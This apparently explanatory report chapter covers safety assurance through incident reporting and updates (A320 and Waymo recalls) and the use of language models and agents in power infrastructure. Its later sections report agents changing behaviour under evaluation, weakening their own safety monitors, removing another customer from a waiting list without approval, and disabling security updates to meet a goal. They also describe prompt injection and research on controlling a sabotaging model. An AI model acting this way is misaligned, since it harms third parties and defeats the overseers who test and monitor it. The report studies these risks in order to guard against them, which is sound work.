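Some faults get past every test and show up only in service. To help find such faults in aircraft, airlines must report certain incidents, such as a malfunction of the flight controls, and investigators look for the cause. The aviation authority can then issue an airworthiness directive, which bars every affected aircraft from flying unless its operator carries out a stated fix. Bloomfield and Rushby see great value in this process because even a harmless incident may reveal a fault or hazard that the original analysis missed and that could later cause a catastrophe.

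A large fleet in service reveals faults too rare to appear in any test programme. If 6,000 airliners each fly eight hours a day, they accumulate 48,000 flight hours a day, and a malfunction that happens once in ten million hours will appear about every seven months.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without any command from its pilots. The descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, which ran software version L104.

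On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and some programs cope with this better than others. EASA says a software update introduced the weakness. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list suggested in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* that a new if-then condition in the code could in theory be more vulnerable to such errors than anything in earlier versions. A FlightGlobal article linked in the same message describes the update as a protection against in-flight loss of control.

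EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. It covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026 and still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". EASA acted before anyone had proved the cause because, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

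Airlines had to replace L104 with a version called L103+ before each aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. Some of the computers could load L103+, while others needed a hardware change. The directive also banned airlines from reinstalling L104. Airbus soon reported that the work was nearly complete, according to The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

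The fix was quick partly because L103+ already existed. A new patch would have needed its own development evidence and would have had no service record. Going back to L103+ meant losing whatever protection L104 had added. The July directive lets airlines install later versions that Airbus has approved.

### Why imperfect repairs still help

The fleet kept flying for the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the directive. Peter Bishop built a statistical model of fleets that keep flying while software faults are found and repaired. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it shows that under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes such a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

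A simplified example shows why. Suppose a fault causes an incident once in a million flight hours, and the fleet will fly 50 million hours. Without a repair, there will be about 50 incidents. Now suppose engineers respond to each incident with a repair that takes 100,000 flight hours to develop and install, during which the fleet can expect another 0.1 incidents. One repair in ten fails or introduces an equally bad fault. The expected number of incidents is then

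(1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.2.

A repair that introduced a fault ten times as frequent would add only about two incidents before the next repair was in place. The first would prompt work on that repair, and about one more would happen during the 100,000 hours it takes. Littlewood's cautious rule, which counts only failure-free operation since the last change, still holds for any one version. The fleet gets safer on average, but nobody can be sure that the latest repair was an improvement.

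The calculation is based on the number of incidents, so it is reassuring only if most incidents are survivable. Aviation's ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe helps to ensure that they are, but the 737 MAX's MCAS software depended on one sensor. The fleet kept flying after the first crash, and the second came less than five months later. When the first incident is a disaster, the fleet needs a safe interim measure, which may mean grounding it.

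### Safety performance indicators

Operators can get earlier warnings by checking whether the smaller claims behind a safety argument hold in practice. A safety performance indicator sets a threshold for one of these claims. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car is supposed to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Passing closer usually harms nobody, but frequent breaches show that the car is not behaving as its developers argued it would.

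Suppose the developers allow one breach per 100,000 miles and estimate that one breach in 1,000 ends in a collision. That gives one collision per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week can expect ten breaches a week and one collision about every two years. If a software release doubles both rates, engineers will probably see about 20 breaches in the first week. The old software would produce 20 or more by chance in only about one week in 290. Collisions would rise to about one a year, an increase that could take years to notice.

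The link between breaches and collisions may also change. A release might pass passengers of parked cars at 90 centimetres and walking pace, which adds breaches but little danger, while reacting more slowly to children who run into the road. With a learned system, the car usually also measures the distance with its own perception, so if it misses a pedestrian, it fails to record the breach. Developers therefore need an independent check, such as people reviewing a random sample of the recordings.

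### What a change does to the evidence

Engineers seldom repeat every test after changing a conventional program. They trace which other parts call the changed code or read the data it writes, and re-test those. If a programmer changes how a signal controller displays a pedestrian countdown, and the new code only reads the timers, the engineers can re-test just the display. If the new code also writes to the timers, they have to re-test everything that uses them. This method depends on knowing every way a change can matter, and a list of affected functions would not necessarily reveal that a new version copes less well with radiation.

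Retraining a neural network offers no such shortcut, because training adjusts most or all of the weights, and each weight can influence the answer to many inputs. Suppose a network gets 5,000 of 100,000 test images wrong, and a retrained version gets 4,000 wrong. The new version may have corrected 3,000 old mistakes and made 2,000 new ones, on images that the system used to handle safely. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues named these new mistakes "negative flips" and proposed ways to train a replacement that makes fewer of them.

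Large changes in a model's behavior can go unannounced. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the language model GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime from composite numbers 84% of the time in March 2023 but only 51% of the time in June. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A user who had tested only the March version would have had no reason to expect the drop.

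Regulators can approve a plan for changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use AI include in their original application a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. A maker might plan to retrain a model on images from a new brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it detects at least 95% of strokes in a set of test scans. The maker would not need a new application for that update, but would need one for any change outside the plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning in service.

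These plans rely on repeating the whole test because retraining may alter anything. The test loses value if developers keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%. Limiting the number of attempts would remove this problem, but using fresh test data for each version would not.

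Regulators can also require approval when a system's conditions of use change. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo submitted because it was expanding to new areas and introducing a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo's 2026 recalls show the loop from incident report to software update in a system that relies on trained models. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers the first half of the history.

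| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all 3,871 affected cars |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides start again in Phoenix |
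| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo said that in the spring incidents its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

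It did not prevent two incidents in November. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

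Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November. The cars stay off freeways until it has one. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed that recall.

Keeping the cars off freeways limits their operational design domain to the streets where Waymo has its strong safety record. This is much easier to justify than new driving software, although some passengers will make longer trips on city streets instead. Lifting the restriction is harder to justify because California wants evidence that the corrections work. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures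 without entering any. Several cars that pass the same cones on the same night count as roughly one closure.

It is also unclear how much the June update helped. Waymo listed at least 13 cases in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but these counts cannot be meaningfully compared without the freeway miles driven in each period. ConsumerAffairs notes that US companies must report crashes but generally do not have to disclose their mileage. The crash-reporting requirement also does not cover a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything.

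An earlier Waymo repair may also have failed. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

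Self-driving cars in the same fleet run much the same software, so they usually share the same faults. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes how a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, because it misjudged how the pickup would move. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo made the same mistake. Waymo then updated every car within weeks, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

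A faulty update spreads just as fast, unless the company installs it on a few cars first. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes an incident every 50,000 miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. If 40 cars had the update, the first incident would come after about six days, but if 4,000 had it, there would be 16 incidents a day. Knight Capital also had new code on only some of its machines, but this was an accident, and nobody was checking whether those machines behaved differently.

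### Estimating failure rates by situation

Waymo's strong record on city streets said little about closed freeway lanes, and a single average can hide such weak spots. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep a separate, continuously updated estimate for each situation. Developers divide the operating conditions into combinations such as rain at night or fog at dawn. A trained component runs in shadow mode or behind a safety guard, and each correct or wrong answer updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. With no prior information, the estimated chance of success in a situation is

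(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2).

The estimate starts at one half and moves towards the observed rate as evidence accumulates. If the car can't identify the situation with certainty, the method divides the evidence between the possibilities. For example, if the car assigns an 80% probability to rain and misses a pedestrian, the method counts 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

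Herd and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that detects objects in road images, using 10,000 labelled images. The table gives the results for detecting people.

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

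The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. It would also be misleading for a company that moved the cars to a foggier city. If a fifth of the pedestrians there appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the network would find about 57% of all pedestrians. The estimate for fog is rough, since finding 5 out of 22 pedestrians is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 45%. The method's results include this uncertainty, so developers can see where to collect more data or restrict driving. These detection rates are for single images, so they do not measure how often a car would fail to notice someone in time.

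Misidentifying the situation can badly distort estimates where data are scarce. If the system wrongly filed 1% of the clear daytime results under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that fog would rise from 25% to about 51%. Developers also have to choose the right conditions to track. Weather and light would not have separated closed freeway lanes from open ones, and adding more conditions quickly spreads the data thin, since ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations.

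After retraining, the old counts describe a network that is no longer in use. Developers can run the new version of a detector on the stored images and count again, provided they did not train it on those images. As with shadow running, this does not work for a model that steers the car, because its decisions would have changed the images.

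## Language models and AI agents in infrastructure

The developers of a network that finds runways in camera images can list the conditions in which it must work, but a large language model has no fixed task. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The model can then summarise a maintenance log, write a program or answer questions about a power grid. An AI agent connects a language model to tools, such as a database, a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task of many steps without a person approving each one.

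### Where operators use them

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI is becoming essential to American energy, transport and communications, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to contain.

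That warning covers AI of every kind. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, gives more detail. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. Engineers commonly sort an operator's computers into levels, and the document gives examples of established and possible AI uses at each one.

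| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | None directly, but their data can train models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room supervision of a process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
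| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of exported data |

Language models are typically found on the business networks, and the models closer to the equipment are mostly of the older, single-purpose kind.

Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 US utilities in April 2026, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. All of the utilities were piloting or using traditional AI, 68% were piloting or using generative AI (which produces text or images), and 38% were piloting or using agents. The figures don't separate small trials from everyday use. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use generative AI for first drafts and agents for multistep processes. The utility declined to name those processes.

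Regulators have little more information. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, because the extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear". A research project described in RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* starts from the same problem in Britain. Operators may not know much either. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without those records, utilities would struggle to learn from incidents as airlines do.

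Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on a model in a distant data centre to plan its recovery from a blackout, the blackout might cut off its access to the model. CISA advises operators to ask vendors whether their products can run on site or without a constant internet connection.

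### Advice and control

An operator can design its network so that a model only gives advice. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. A model that receives only copies of the data cannot open a valve, so its advice can affect the plant only through a person. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports, for example, that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI aids for grid operators in its own operations centre, to support the operators' judgement. How much protection the person adds depends on whether they can check the advice independently, as with the FAA's SMART tool.

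The agencies are much more cautious about letting AI directly influence equipment. In their guidance, which is entirely voluntary, they warn that a problem can then escalate before operators notice it. They want operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

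Agents make it harder to tell which systems control equipment. Suppose an agent on the business network files a maintenance request to take a pump out of service, and a technician who receives forty such requests a week carries it out without checking it. The agent has in effect switched off the pump, even though it never used the control network. Operators therefore have to treat any output as control if people or other programs act on it without checking.

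In May 2026, agencies from five countries advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

### Four assumptions that agents strain

Engineers write and check autopilot software against a written specification. People often give an agent a goal instead, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ability to pursue underspecified goals among the features that distinguish agents from other language-model systems. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart. Engineers can forbid this only if someone thinks of it. The designers of MCAS overlooked a hazard even in a function with one narrow purpose, and an agent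 with a command line has far more ways to satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its intent.

Statistical testing requires a stable operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs a system receives in use. Staff change the questions they ask a language model as they discover what it can do, and attackers can change the inputs by hiding instructions in an email or document that an agent will read (prompt injection). The vendor may also replace the model. If a maintenance assistant answers 3,000 typical questions without a serious mistake, its owner can claim with 95% confidence that it makes serious mistakes on fewer than one in 1,000 such questions. That result gives no assurance about how the assistant will handle a supplier's manual containing a planted instruction.

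Even a low error rate per step adds up over a long task. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in one step out of 1,000, it will make at least one in about 9.5% of tasks with 100 steps. Agents may also respond differently to identical requests, partly because developers usually build randomness into a language model's output. The arithmetic of failure-free testing still holds, because it already treats each failure as a matter of chance, but one good answer doesn't show that an agent will handle the same request correctly every time. An agent that mishandles a particular request one time in 20 will pass a single test of that request 95% of the time, and testers would need 59 passes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

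Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but recognises 2,700 of them as tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 300 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they can't correct the bound.

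Conventional software has also behaved differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers revealed the cars' true emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a trained model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, which none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use, but it still lists models' awareness of evaluation as a limitation. Shadow running, in which the model receives real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, gets closer to real conditions.

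The last assumption is that the system can take only a limited set of actions. A trading program sends only short messages containing a few numbers. If a grid operator allows a model to switch off up to three of 200 lines, the model has about 1.3 million possible answers, and a program can check whichever one it gives. An agent with a command line can enter any command. The agencies' guidance on agents therefore recommends restricting which tools and commands an agent can use, and preventing it from changing its own permissions.

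A runtime monitor must be protected from changes by the system it monitors. Separate hardware used to ensure this. A traffic signal controller, for example, can't alter the conflict monitor's list of forbidden green combinations, because the monitor is a separate device. But an AI agent and its monitor may both be programs on computers that the agent can reach. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Simplex gives no guarantee if the main controller can change the monitor, so the agent must not have write access to the monitor or its records.

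### A switching plan that a program can check

Some tasks suit a language model better because conventional software can check the answer. One such task arises on days of high fire risk, when utilities switch off power lines that might start a fire. The power those lines carried moves to other lines and may overload them. Switching off one more line can sometimes relieve the overload, because electricity divides itself among the available routes according to their physical properties, not their capacity.

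*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a general language model trained to choose those extra lines by imitating decisions that a conventional optimiser had computed. The model receives a compact description of the grid and must propose candidate plans in a restricted format that existing grid software can read and check. The software then evaluates the plans.

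A full guard for such a model would first use a simple program to check that every item on the list is a real line that operators are willing to switch off, and that the list is not too long. A conventional power-flow program would then calculate the load on every remaining line and reject the plan if any line is over its limit. Finally, the power-flow program would remove each remaining line and generator in turn and recalculate, because grid operators require the system to survive the loss of any single component. *GridMind* (2025) presents an agent that runs this last test with a conventional solver.

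Suppose a city needs 300 megawatts (MW) and four lines supply it. Three can carry 160 MW each, and an older one can carry 60 MW. The lines have the same electrical properties, so the power divides equally among those in service.

| Plan | Load on each line | Load after losing one more line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off nothing | 75 MW | 100 MW | Rejected, because the older line is already over its limit |
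| Switch off the older line | 100 MW | 150 MW | Accepted |
| Switch off the older line and one other | 150 MW | 300 MW | Rejected, because the last line would carry nearly twice its limit |

The third plan looks safe until the program simulates the loss of another line. If the program rejects every plan, the operators use their existing procedures, such as changing which power stations run or cutting off some customers.

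This is the same idea as black-box Simplex, in which the monitor checks a proposed plan without considering how the controller produced it. A model wastes time if half its plans are bad, but the bad plans don't reach the grid. The checks are also quick. On a grid with 5,000 lines, testing the loss of every line takes 100 seconds if each calculation takes a fiftieth of a second.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for power systems in general. The language model interprets the request and calls the tools, trusted software calculates every number, and a verification step checks the result against physical and operational limits before an operator sees it. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested several language models on 150 multiple-choice questions about power flow. Without tools, the models got between 42.7%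 and 49.3% right. When they could write inputs for a simulator, run it and read the results, they got between 97.3% and 100% right.

### What the power-flow check misses

The simulator ran correctly in that experiment. The few remaining errors, at most four in 150 questions, came from models misinterpreting something during their reasoning. A power-flow check can miss the same kind of error, because it can confirm that a plan overloads nothing even when the model answered a different question from the one the operator asked. If the operator wanted to keep a hospital's second supply line in service and the model overlooked this, the plan may still pass.

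A plan can pass the checks even if it defeats the purpose of the grid. If the model proposed cutting off the whole city, no line would be overloaded, and the loss of another component would make no difference. Engineers therefore have to require that customers keep their supply, and decide which customers come first if there isn't enough for everyone. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* raises the concern that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance, which it could do without exceeding any line limit.

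A grid check also depends on accurate data. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation found that one regional coordinator's tools for this kind of analysis had been ineffective for most of the four hours before the blackout, at first because their data did not reflect the failure of a line. Like an order limit in trading, a grid check should reject a plan if the data it uses are missing or inconsistent, though this doesn't help if the data are wrong but plausible.

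Engineers also choose which physics to include. The optimiser that supplied the training examples used simplified equations that leave out voltage, so a plan that is safe under those equations might leave part of the grid with voltage too low. A fuller power-flow calculation would catch this, but it would still miss the swings in the first seconds after a switch opens, because it describes the grid after it has settled. The order of switching also matters, because a plan to switch off three lines may end in a safe arrangement but pass through an unsafe one after the second switch. The program should therefore check every step.

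Testing one loss at a time misses combinations of losses. The same 5,000 lines form about 12.5 million pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take almost three days. A wildfire that reaches two lines in the same valley can disable both at once. This is a common-cause failure, like those that disable redundant computers together. Engineers can add the most plausible pairs to the list, but only those they think of.

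Repeated attempts also make the check more likely to accept a bad plan. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, and that on a difficult day no good plan exists. If the model proposes one plan, the risk of acceptance is 0.1%. If the software keeps requesting plans until one passes, up to 500 different plans, the risk is about 39%, assuming the check's errors are unrelated. Limiting the number of attempts and calling an engineer after a long run of rejections reduces this risk.

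Finally, a check on one operator's plan cannot cover what other operators do. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of operators that used AI. The grid's overall performance began to decline because operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and the others struggled to respond to unexpected moves. This can happen even when each plan is sound by itself. Trading has the same problem when many firms sell at once while staying within their own limits. An exchange can halt its market, but a grid operator cannot pause the demand for electricity.

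### A handover summary has no such check

Suppose the same utility uses a language model to summarise the control-room log for the next shift. The log has 400 entries and the summary has 12. A program can confirm that every time, name and measurement in the summary appears in the log, which would catch invented ones. But it can't determine that the summary should have included entry 317, about a protective relay that tripped twice and reset itself, because no equation determines which entries matter. A person could check by reading all 400 entries, but then the summary would save no time. A second model could look for omissions, but different models often make the same mistakes.

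Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first, and mistakes there are equally hard to see. If a transformer fails two years after a model ranked it a low priority, the model may have been wrong, or the failure may have been bad luck.

An agent's apparent success can be just as misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user the result they had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Anyone who checked only whether the user got that result would have recorded a success.

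### Whether to guard the model or make it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argue that engineers should concentrate on the second. As in their earlier work, they would leave the model untrusted and rely on guards outside it. They think aligning an opaque model, meaning making it behave as people intend, is intractable.

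Bloomfield and Rushby's best argument is that further training suppresses many of a language model's harmful outputs but will probably leave huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. Suppose a model has 100,000 defects and each one causes a failure once in ten million requests. Together they cause one failure in 100 requests. Finding and removing 1,000 of them would take a great deal of work and would lower the failure rate only from 1% to 0.99%. An external check can stop failures from defects that nobody has found. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the harm depends on the application, so engineers can't work out how dependable a model needs to be until they know what people will use it for.

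The obvious objection to relying on a guard is that it needs something to check. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that when a system's main function needs AI, checking it will probably need AI too, and they ask for checkers that are different from the main model and demonstrably more reliable. Showing that a checker is more reliable raises the problems of testing a model again. Their case also relied on a forecast, made in October 2025, that the urgent dangers would come from systems "only a little more powerful than those available today". Pendleton and colleagues now describe AI's gains in capability as rapid and disorienting. A more capable agent may find gaps in a guard that a weaker one would miss, which makes the guard harder to design but is hardly a reason to do without one.

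Many AI developers put more effort into the model itself. They train it to follow people's intentions, test it for dangerous behaviour and use interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal activity what it is computing. Their strongest argument is that a rule covers only the cases its author thought of, while a well-trained model may act sensibly in a case nobody foresaw. For example, there may be no rule against an agent silencing a particular alarm during maintenance, but a good model would leave it on. Better models also trip their guards less often, which improves availability.

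None of this gives a bound on the failure rate. Developers can show that a new model misbehaves less than the old one in their tests, but even that comparison is unreliable if the model recognises the tests. Interpretability could help because it doesn't rely on the model's outward behaviour, but researchers can explain only parts of what a large model does. The two camps also overlap. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a powerful model might be deliberately sabotaging its work, and tested ways to use it safely with a weaker, more trusted model checking its work.

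A third group wants mathematical guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a system with a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to that model. Their best argument is that a proof covers cases no tester would think of. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a small, trusted program can check it, so the proof could even come from an untrusted AI.

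The usual objection to such proofs is that they are only as good as the world model and the specification. The ACAS Xu proofs had the same weakness, since they do not cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. The power grid is an unusually favourable case because its equations have been known for more than a century and its limits are numbers, whereas there are no equations for how a shift team will respond to a badly written summary.

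These approaches hardly conflict for the switching plan. The power-flow program is an external guard, its equations are a world model, and better training leads the language model to produce fewer plans that the guard rejects. The disagreement matters most for tasks that are both dangerous and impossible to check. Bloomfield and Rushby's position implies leaving such tasks to people, and the official guidance on agents implies much the same.

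Keeping people in charge also has drawbacks, particularly when speed matters. An intruder can spread through a network in minutes, so waiting for approval may do more damage than an agent's occasional mistake. The US standards institute NIST is planning guidance on trustworthy AI in infrastructure, and *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) includes agents that respond autonomously to cyberattacks among its examples, provided they have tested and verified guardrails. A utility can tolerate unchecked decisions from an agent that can only disconnect office computers, because its mistakes are limited and easy to reverse. If the agent can also disconnect controllers in a water treatment plant, one mistake could leave the staff unable to see how much chlorine is going into the water.
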